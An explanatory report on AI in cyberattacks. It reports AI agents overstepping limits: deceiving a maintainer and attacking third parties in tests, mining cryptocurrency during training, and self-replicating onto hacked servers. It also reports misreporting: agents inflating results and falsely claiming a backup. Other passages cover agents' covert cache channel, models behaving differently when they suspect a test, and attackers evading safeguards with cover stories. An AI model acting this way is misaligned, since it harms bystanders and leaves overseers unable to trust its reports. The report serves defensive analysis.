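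The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been careless, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion makes it seem acceptable to finish the task. They suspect that training which rewards finished tasks encourages this, but they couldn't check because they didn't have the details of Anthropic's training.

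So the original question may not have a yes-or-no answer. The model could answer correctly about the maintainer when asked, but that answer had no visible influence on it during the attack. This evidence is limited because it comes from simulations and relies on the model's own statements, which may not describe what actually produced its behaviour. A replay also can't show what was happening in the original run. But the results make it hard to treat the incident as a simple misunderstanding that better information would have prevented.

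Willison found the incident unsurprising, given that AISI had disabled the filters and left the agents free to use the internet. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why they chose to deceive them. Nobody had asked for deception, and most runs didn't involve it. The impossible task explains the deception better, but not fully, because AISI found that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

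More than one model behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises that offered a chance to attack an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the third party in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model concluded in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

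Three other Anthropic models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) did so in 1% of runs or fewer. However, they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Their lower rates may come from better values or from being better at spotting tests, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

When Mythos 5 did hold back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an account, while Opus 5 and its successors mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or against the rules. This difference matters especially for social engineering, because a model held back only by captchas will deceive more people as it gets better at solving them.

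### Better than people, or just cheaper

The claim that AI could manipulate people at a superhuman level can mean either that it would succeed where even the best human deceivers fail, or only that it would do as well as a skilled person for far less money. The evidence for the second meaning is much stronger.

AI roughly matched human experts' click rates in 2024, with a wide margin of error. Click rates can't show much more than that, because skilled people already get 54% and even a perfect deceiver would get less than twice as many clicks. To show superhuman ability, an AI would have to get people to do things they almost never do for a human, such as giving a stranger an administrator's password despite training and a written rule against it. The week-long romance study comes closer to testing this, but its request was harmless and its human operators were a weak comparison.

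The GitHub incident doesn't show superhuman skill either, because human attackers were using fake contributors, and second accounts to agree with the first, long before AI could. The closest human precedent is the attack on XZ Utils, a small compression program that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for more than two years, while other accounts pressed its tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually got that control and put a backdoor in two released versions. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins had slowed slightly.

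Jia Tan got much further than Mythos 5, mainly by waiting. Mythos 5 asked a stranger to accept its code straight away, and argued when challenged. An AI can in principle wait easily, and this one was persistent. But knowing when to leave people alone for six months is a different skill, and an agent that has to finish a test has no reason to wait that long. With more time and a better plan, the same model might have carried out a much more dangerous attack.

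An AI can get more clicks than a skilled person, even if its messages are less convincing, by writing to far more people. Suppose a skilled person can research and write to 16 people in a day, and 54% of them click. The attacker gets eight or nine clicks. An AI that is only half as convincing, but writes to a thousand people, gets 270. These volumes are invented, but the conclusion holds for any attacker who doesn't care which victims click.

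When an attacker needs to deceive one particular person, quality matters more than volume, and the AI's record against alert people is still poor. Two accounts told Demir that he was wrong, but he could check by running the code. The bookkeeper can't test an invoice that way, but can phone the trade fair on a number from its official website, a check that doesn't depend on how well the email was written.

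## Using hardware in ways its makers did not intend

Tarn's bookkeeper could have exposed the fake invoice with one phone call, but the firm has no equally simple way to check its equipment. Attackers can repurpose a device by using its physical side effects, such as the fan noise from Tarn's isolated computer. They can give a device a new function, such as hiding a remote-control program in the office printer. They can also take over its computing power, such as by making a server do calculations for them. These forms overlap, since a hijacked printer also supplies a little computing power. Attackers can repurpose online services too, and a later section covers how OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face.

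Many defences are designed around the intended uses of equipment. Tarn's firewall filters network connections, so it can't stop data that leave the building as sound. The contractor checks the laptops and the file server for intruders, but not the printer. Stolen computing power is hard to spot because a hijacked server still runs programs, as it is meant to, but for somebody else's benefit. To catch any of this, a defender has to notice an effect, such as a printer contacting the file server at night or an unexplained electricity bill.

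### Two circuits that nobody designed

The best-known examples of unintended hardware use come from experiments rather than attacks. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex wanted to see what an automatic search would do with a real chip if the search didn't have to follow the usual rules of circuit design. The chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by software. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using 100 of the cells to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. That is easy with a clock, but the circuit had none, and a cycle of either tone lasted much longer than a cell took to respond.

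The search started from 50 random circuits. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played the tones, and scored how much the circuit's output differed between tones. It then produced the next 50 by combining and slightly altering the better ones. The best circuit worked perfectly after about 4,100 rounds, and the full run of 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks.

Thompson then froze cells to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and freezing some of those made the circuit worse even though they had no connection through which they could affect the output. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

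*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a later experiment, a search for a circuit of ten transistors whose output would rise and fall steadily, 25,000 times a second. The circuit had no capacitor, the part that normally sets the rhythm. Steady oscillation was very unlikely to appear by chance, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers.

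Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced this result. Whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit, and would probably have left out the computer on the next desk. A defender who lists the ways information can leave a room may likewise leave out one that matters.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses such experiments to warn that powerful search software may satisfy the stated goal in a way its user never imagined, even if the software isn't an agent with aims of its own. The experiments support that warning well. They also support the premise that real systems contain undiscovered routes, since the circuits relied on physical effects that designers normally try to suppress.

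The two searches are much weaker evidence that an AI could attack through hardware. Each kept whatever scored well, without a plan or any knowledge of radios. Thompson's could also run about 250,000 tests on the actual chip, which an attacker can't do with the computer in Tarn's test hall.

Practising on a duplicate of the target also helps an attacker less with hardware than with software, because chips of the same design differ slightly, while copies of a program are identical. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Swapping the transistors in one of Layzell's oscillators for supposedly identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. However, Thompson's search needed only another 100 rounds to produce a perfect circuit in the new position, so an attacker that could adapt to the target hardware during the attack might overcome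 such differences.

### What people have made hardware do

Human researchers have gone further than blind search because they can use physics to work out which side effects might be useful. Rowhammer is an example. Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charges leak, so the memory typically restores them about 15 times a second. Reading one row repeatedly disturbs the charges in the rows next to it, and enough reads before the next restoration can flip a neighbouring bit. In 2014, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

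The program reads only memory it has permission to read, yet doing so flips bits in memory it has no permission to access. In 2015, Google researchers used such flips to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user's account.

Rowhammer has serious practical limits. The attacker usually must already be running a program on the machine, and can't freely choose which bit to flip because the weak spots differ from one memory module to the next. Error-correcting memory repairs many of the errors. Manufacturers have also added circuits that refresh the rows next to a heavily used one, although researchers have repeatedly bypassed them.

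Unlike Rowhammer, which changes data, side-channel attacks reveal it. The most famous ones on processors are the Spectre family, which became public in 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the discarded work can still leave observable traces. For instance, it may have brought some data into the cache, a small and fast memory inside the processor. An attacker can detect this by timing how long it takes to fetch that data.

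The original Spectre demonstration read about 10 kilobytes per second, fast enough to read a 256-bit encryption key in about three milliseconds. A later version worked over a network, without running any of the attacker's code on the victim's machine, but it leaked only about 15 bits an hour, so the same key would take about 17 hours.

Processor makers can't simply remove the guessing, because modern processors owe much of their speed to it. New attacks keep appearing. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports one from the research group VUSec. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes three more side-channel flaws, which could expose one process's data to another on rented cloud machines.

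Covert channels out of a computer with no network connection are usually much slower. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University have built many of them, including the fan, heat, light and memory-radio methods from the first section. The table gives the highest rates they reported and the time each would need if every bit arrived correctly.

| Method and receiver | Highest rate | 256-bit key | 1-megabyte drawing |
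|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, to a computer next to it | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 114 years |
| Fan noise, to a phone in the room | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | about a year |
| Radio from memory, to a basic phone | 2 bits a second | 2 minutes | 46 days |
| Radio from memory, to a dedicated receiver | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Hard-drive light, to a light sensor | 4,000 bits a second | under 0.1 seconds | 33 minutes |

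The receiver also has to be close. The heat method worked over about 40 centimetres and the fan method over about eight metres. The memory's radio signals reached 5.5 metres with the phone and about 30 metres with the dedicated receiver. The hard-drive light method needs a clear line of sight.

Greater intelligence wouldn't help much with most of these limits. A fan can change speed only so quickly, and people in the room may hear it. But a clever attacker can choose what to send. Tarn's calibration data might consist of 500 32-bit numbers, which the fan could transmit in about 18 hours, while a hundred megabytes of drawings would take about a century.

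### What AI has found so far

There seems to be no public example of an AI discovering a new physical effect like Rowhammer or getting data out of an air-gapped computer. The evidence for AI-discovered side channels comes mostly from software readings and from processors whose general weaknesses people already understood.

According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, a 2023 system called AgentSCA was the first to apply a language-model agent to physical side channels. The model read a description of the hardware, wrote a script to probe it, and improved the script using statistics from each test. This could make such attacks cheaper and reduce the expertise they need. But AgentSCA was built for side-channel analysis, so it doesn't show that an agent would choose a side-channel attack without being directed to.

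Lyu and colleagues automated the earlier stage of working out how an unfamiliar processor behaves. Their AI agents design experiments, write the test programs, run them on the chip and interpret the measurements. The researchers gave the agents 26 questions about features that Spectre-type attacks depend on, such as how far ahead the processor works after a guess. On one commercial chip, 16 of the questions had answers that could be checked independently. The agents got these right in 81% of attempts, and answered 15 of the 16 correctly at least once in five attempts. On a simulated processor whose settings the researchers had hidden, the agents were right 83% of the time.

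The agents also tended to settle on an explanation without running the controls that would rule out others. Lyu and colleagues had to add a program that blocked a conclusion until the measurements could distinguish it from other explanations. A timing measurement can have several causes, so an attacking AI would find it harder to tell whether it had succeeded than it would with an exploit. It would also still have to build an attack from what it learned about how a processor makes predictions.

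The strongest evidence of discovery comes from iPhones. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways that an app with no special permissions could detect what else the user was doing. iOS lets apps read some general statistics about the phone, such as its memory and network use. A language model read the system's documentation and suggested readings that might reveal the user's activity. A checking process then removed any that didn't exist, that an ordinary app couldn't take, or that didn't help distinguish one activity from another.

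The system found 39 measurements that nobody had reported before. Using these and the known ones, it identified which of 100 apps was open 98.1% of the time and which of 100 websites the user was visiting 96.7% of the time. A random guess would be right 1% of the time. When the researchers excluded every channel known from earlier iOS studies, accuracy fell only to 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites.

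Blocking a list of known channels is a poor defence against this attack, because Apple could have blocked every published channel and still left almost as much exposed. The main tests used older versions of iOS, but in a smaller test on iOS 26.4.2 the attack still identified apps 82.0% of the time and websites 96.5% of the time. It requires the victim to install a malicious app and let it run in the background, and it reveals activities rather than passwords. Xu and colleagues deliberately left out power use, radio emissions and direct measurements of the processor, which they say would need new measuring methods and new checks.

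AI agents may already have built a covert channel in a processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, OpenAI's test agents communicated through cache timing, without a network or shared files. Security researchers have known since at least 2005 that programs can communicate through a cache, so this would be a known kind of channel in a new setting.

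Other AI discoveries that involve hardware are software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that an internal AI model helped find in EDK II, the open-source project behind most servers' firmware (the built-in software that starts a machine). The flaw could matter a great deal to an attacker, but it is a programming mistake, and exploiting it doesn't require using the server in a new way. FrontierCyber's targets also included hardware, but breaking into a device doesn't have to involve exploiting its physical properties.

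### Running on the victim's computers

AI models need a lot of computing power, so an attack program that relies on one usually has to keep contacting a remote server. Defenders can look for that traffic and block it. In 2025 the security company Dreadnode tried to avoid this traffic by using an AI model on the victim's computer. Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs come with such a model.

In the test, described in *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025), Dreadnode's program told Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to find a badly configured service that runs with administrator rights, use it to gain those rights, and create a file as proof. The model wrote a little code at a time, using each result to write the next piece, until it succeeded. If the attacker had done this at Tarn, a firewall that blocked the laptop's calls to an unknown server wouldn't have stopped the privilege escalation, though it could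 still have stopped the drawings from leaving.

Quartz reports that the model needed more help than the researchers had hoped. Dreadnode wrote special tools for it and used a stronger AI, Claude Code, to refine its instructions. Most computers also had no AI model installed and no chip powerful enough to run one well. The test showed that malware can use a victim's AI for a narrow task, but a complete intrusion like the one at Tarn would be far harder for a model that needed so much help with one step.

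*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious experiment that had AI agents break into a server and install a working AI model there. Each agent was told to find a vulnerability in a web application, extract login details, and copy a model to the machine along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

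| Model | Got full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The Claude models were already excellent at getting into these servers, so nearly all of their improvement was in getting the copy to work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and produced a working copy in 33% of the rest, or about 15% of all its runs.

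"Self-replicate" is accurate only for the Qwen models, which are open-weight. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't copy their own parameters, which stay on their companies' servers, so they copied a Qwen model instead. To escape from its developer, an AI would first have to steal its own parameters, which this experiment didn't test.

The Qwen copies could continue the attack. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy broke into a server in Finland and started another, which did the same to a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each server had a different vulnerability. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not how often it would succeed. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate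 was 9% at the second server and 6% at the third.

These were very easy targets. Each had one simple vulnerability, no active defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. In a real attack, the agent would have to find vulnerable servers with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) and enough disk space for the model. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes.

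A program that copies itself keeps spreading only if each copy produces, on average, at least one more. At a 33% success rate, each copy would have to attack about three suitable servers before defenders shut it down. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Suitable servers will become easier to find if capable models get smaller and more companies buy GPUs.

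Guan and colleagues reduced the need for GPUs in a different way. Their test worm puts a copy of its AI model on any captured machine that has a suitable GPU. Captured machines without one send their prompts to a machine that has one, so even a small networked device is useful to the worm. At Tarn, the worm could attack from the printer while a powerful workstation ran the model.

In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The researchers give the first percentage as 73.8%, which seems to be a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm identified on average. The worm also read published warnings about three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training had ended, and exploited them. But the researchers had put known weaknesses on the machines, and a week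 is a long time for a worm to go unnoticed, especially one that doesn't try to hide.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Researchers told the agents in all of these experiments to take over computers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open-source agent called ROME, describes a case in which nobody gave the agent such an instruction. ROME's developers were training it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted them to a burst of security violations from their training servers. These included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by doing large amounts of calculation.

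The developers first suspected a misconfigured system or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times, always while the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent's own actions had led to them. It had used the servers' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone control the machine remotely. None of its tasks included or required either action.

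The case is fairly good evidence that an agent in training misused its hardware without being asked to, but it's unclear why. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects", which suggests that the agent mined cryptocurrency as a means to some other end. It's hard to see what that end was, since mining wouldn't help the agent pass a programming test. Criminals often mine cryptocurrency on hijacked servers, so the agent had probably read about the practice and may have been imitating it.

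The agent may instead have installed software containing a hidden miner, which would have produced traffic at the same times. The developers' reading of the logs counts against this, but the agent would also have initiated that installation. They don't say how much it mined or who would have received the money, and knowing the recipient especially could help settle the question.

Mining cryptocurrency on someone else's servers is an old practice, so ROME's behaviour wasn't inventive. It was hard to prevent because the agent had permission to run code on those machines. The firewall caught it only because of its network traffic. If the agent had used the GPUs for its own calculations and left the results on the server, there would have been no suspicious traffic, and to detect the misuse the developers would have had to compare the work their GPUs were doing with the work they had assigned.

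## Attacks that people carry out with AI

People started the attacks in this section, using AI to get someone else's data or money. ROME, by contrast, mined cryptocurrency without being told to.

AI can raise a novice's skill. Suppose Tarn's rival had hired someone who had never written a program, and that person still got the drawings. To credit AI with the success, an investigator would need to know what the attacker could have done without it, and attackers rarely leave evidence of that.

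AI can also multiply an expert's output. The professional who sent Tarn one fake invoice might attack fifty valve makers in the same week. Evidence of this effect would be more victims, or faster break-ins, than the same people could manage with ordinary hacking software. That comparison is demanding because automatic scanners let one person probe thousands of machines long before language models existed.

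Finally, AI can run most of an operation alone. To establish that it did, an investigator has to find out whether the AI or a person decided what to do next when something unexpected happened. Counting the commands the AI issued isn't enough, since a simple script issues commands too.

### Extortion and fraud in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security tests. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the networks, and disguised hacking tools as Microsoft programs. It then read the stolen financial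 records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files but didn't lock any.

One attacker targeted seventeen victims in a month, with a ransom note for each based on that victim's own accounts. This is good evidence that AI multiplied the attacker's output, but weaker evidence about the attacker's skill, because the instruction file already contained the attacker's preferred methods. Anthropic also says people were still directing the operation.

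The same report describes a UK seller who was more clearly a novice. The seller offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, and Anthropic judged that they couldn't have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. It inferred this from their requests for help. The seller may have been lazy rather than ignorant, but constant requests for help with basic problems make ignorance more likely. Anthropic names no victims, so the case shows that a novice could make and advertise ransomware, but not that anyone collected a ransom with it.

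North Korean operatives provide a better test, because employers judged their work. They passed interviews for remote engineering jobs at Western technology companies and kept the jobs, although they seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without Claude. North Korea used to spend years training such workers. The operatives' main purpose was to earn salaries for the government, so this was fraud rather than hacking, but it did put them inside the companies.

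The report also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well and used Claude to write the code. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malware, within two hours of Claude generating them.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

A month after that report, Anthropic noticed a much more automated operation and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

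The group's scaffolding split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped the networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or deciding which data to take.

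Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the number and speed of the requests, which reached several operations per second. Any such percentage depends on what one counts. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a vulnerability, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person's share was only 3–4% of the total time, but it included the decision to attack. The 3–4% also leaves out the time the group spent building the scaffolding.

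Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle seems unlikely to last, because software can easily check whether a password works. By 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal had automated such checks, retesting agents' findings for working access before they went into a report.

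The espionage campaign was unusual for its time. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69% used AI to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others in a victim's network. Most attackers wanted help with preparation, and if they got into a network, they did the work there in some other way.

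Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The Chinese group scored 100. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, but it stood out because its agents linked the techniques without waiting for a person. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

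### Weak passwords in 55 countries

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices filter a company's network traffic and often serve as its remote-access gateway, like the one at Tarn. They had management pages open to the internet, weak passwords, and no second check such as a code from a phone. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found no sign that the attacker had exploited a vulnerability in the devices. The attacker then moved from the firewalls into internal networks and stole the login secrets of every account at several organisations.

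Amazon knows a great deal about this attacker because they left attack plans, victims' data and the source code of the tools on a publicly accessible server. The files show that the attacker used AI from at least two companies to plan attacks and write software. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete map of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to get further in.

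The files also show the limits of this help. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan or debug an exploit that failed. According to the attacker's notes, some attempts failed because the victim had patched its software or closed the necessary connections. The attacker then gave up and looked for an easier target.

This is the best evidence that AI can raise a weak attacker's ability, because AWS could compare the plans with what the person managed to do. Criminals have long scanned the internet for weak passwords without AI, so the number of firewalls is weaker evidence than the fact that a person of low-to-medium skill then got deep into several companies. The same person failed against a well-defended company.

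### Zero-days in the hands of criminals and students

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check on a popular tool for managing servers, though the attacker would still need a valid password. The vulnerability was an exception that a programmer had written into the check, a kind of logic error that fuzzers miss. The criminals planned to attack many victims at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

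Google says it is highly confident that a model helped to find the vulnerability as well as exploit it. It doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it had to judge from the exploit's style. The exploit had long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. This is convincing evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that AI found the vulnerability, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

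*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a case in which Anthropic could watch the search for vulnerabilities directly. A Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had Claude agents search the software of security products and network devices around the clock. The agents read the code, guessed at vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, and tested them on copies of the products in the group's own laboratory. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several in a major product that companies buy to detect intruders.

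This kind of practice at home makes exploits well suited to AI. But the students' case doesn't show what a novice could do, because both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

A French-speaking activist in the same report targeted 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and it worked on at least four sites. Anthropic says the activist also built a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name in stolen records.

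These flaws are new but of known kinds, on the novelty scale used earlier for vulnerabilities. Anthropic says none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique.

### Faster professionals

Established attackers used AI mainly to do more of what they already did. One Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic's evidence links to the group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used that access to reach guests connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers.

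The operation's agents also checked whether security products had started to detect its malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. The defence described in Lockheed Martin's kill-chain paper relied on attackers reusing their tools because new ones cost too much. Anthropic thinks this kind of automation could, at least in theory, let a capable attacker outpace defenders who rely on recognising known malware.

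A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another intrusion, suspected affiliates went from a developer's stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

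Alger (2026), in Security Magazine, reports a similar attack. After an attacker broke into a data-analysis tool, an AI agent found cloud passwords there, used them to get a key to another machine, and copied a database from that machine. Only 6.5% of the banned accounts had used AI for such lateral movement, but these cases suggest it was becoming more common among serious attackers by mid-2026.

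Government agencies have published less about particular cases. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, describes one exception. Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model during the attack to generate commands for exploring a computer and stealing data. Google saw one North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI to analyse known vulnerabilities and check that exploits for them worked.

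### An extortion attack run by an agent

In late June 2026, an AI agent carried out an extortion attack. *JADEPUFFER*, by Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig (2026), calls it the first documented case of agentic ransomware. Sysdig recorded more than 600 separate programs that the agent sent. The agent got in through a known vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched the server for passwords. It then attacked a different company server that held a database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

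The agent's programs contained comments explaining what it was doing and why, which people seldom write in code they will use only once. It also recovered from mistakes very quickly. When it couldn't log in to an administrator account it had created, it worked out that the password hadn't been stored properly and sent a correction 31 seconds later, much faster than a person would have read the error and written the fix.

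The agent decided what to do when something unexpected happened, but it didn't carry out the whole attack alone. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, 2026). The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it hadn't found during the intrusion. A person had probably supplied the password from an earlier theft, so somebody else may have done one of the hardest steps.

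The attack was poorly executed as extortion. The program displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so Clark concludes that a victim who paid still couldn't have recovered the records. The agent wrote in its notes that it had backed up the data before deleting whole databases, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in public documentation, so the agent may have reproduced it from memory and asked the victim to pay a stranger. However, the address is in use and could belong to the attacker.

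If the address did belong to the attacker, a victim who didn't know the key was gone might still have paid. Sysdig later reported that the same operator had returned with ransomware that destroys trained AI models, which can each cost more than $500,000 to train.

### Who gets caught

Investigators saw each of these attacks from one side. Anthropic could read what attackers typed to Claude, but what happened on the victim's side was often harder to see. Sysdig could study the programs that reached the victim but not the instructions behind them, so it couldn't find out where the Bitcoin address came from.

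An AI company also sees only how its own products are used. Claude appears in most of these cases largely because Anthropic publishes detailed accounts, so its frequency here is weak evidence of which models criminals prefer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, in which case each company sees only a few harmless-looking pieces. Stolen accounts make attacks even harder to detect. The French-speaking activist used only other people's access keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from paying customers.

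Open-weight models are the largest gap in the evidence, because an attacker who runs one at home leaves no record with any AI company. The victim may discover the break-in, but usually can't tell from the damage whether a model was involved, let alone which one. Suppose a company catches ten attackers, and they are a fifth of those who use its product. About fifty attackers then used that product, but the number running their own models could be zero or five hundred.

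Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told *Communications of the ACM* that AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure may already have happened without the victims disclosing them (*AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*).

These gaps bias the evidence in different directions. Investigators catch careless attackers more easily, so the known cases may understate what a careful attacker can do with AI. But companies publish their most remarkable cases, and Anthropic says the ones in its 2026 report aren't typical. Most of the publishers also sell AI or security products, and alarming cases help advertise both. The cases therefore show what some attackers have done, but we can't use them to estimate what share of cybercrime uses AI.

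### Whether skill still matters

In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, on his blog Schneier on Security, Schneier argues that computers have separated ability from skill. Hackers once had to understand the systems they attacked. Then "script kiddies" began using tools that others had written, and AI now lets people do far more with even less understanding. This worries him partly because long training usually also teaches people a profession's ethics. For example, many doctors know how to poison someone without being caught, but very few do.

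Others think attackers mostly use AI to commit familiar crimes faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers, like everyone else, use AI most often for research and troubleshooting. Anthropic says that AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals, but even it lists familiar methods: stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing.

Both descriptions can be true, because old methods are what an unskilled person would want a machine to carry out. They conflict only if Schneier means that unskilled people can now attack victims that used to require an expert. The AWS attacker is evidence against that stronger claim, because he or she failed against nearly everything that was properly patched. The students and the activist found new vulnerabilities, but the students had training and nobody knows how skilled the activist was beforehand. Clark says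 that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now carry out a ransomware attack. His own example only partly supports this, because a person probably supplied the crucial password and a more skilled attacker would have kept the encryption key.

Novices could carry out successful cyberattacks before AI agents existed, so it is harder to credit AI when they succeed now. *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* gives the example of Lapsus$, a group of young and relatively unskilled hackers who relied heavily on social engineering.

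Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). This low correlation is compatible with skilled attackers still doing more damage, because part of the score measures how much the model contributed, and a novice needs more from the model than an expert does. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute in Schneier's favour.

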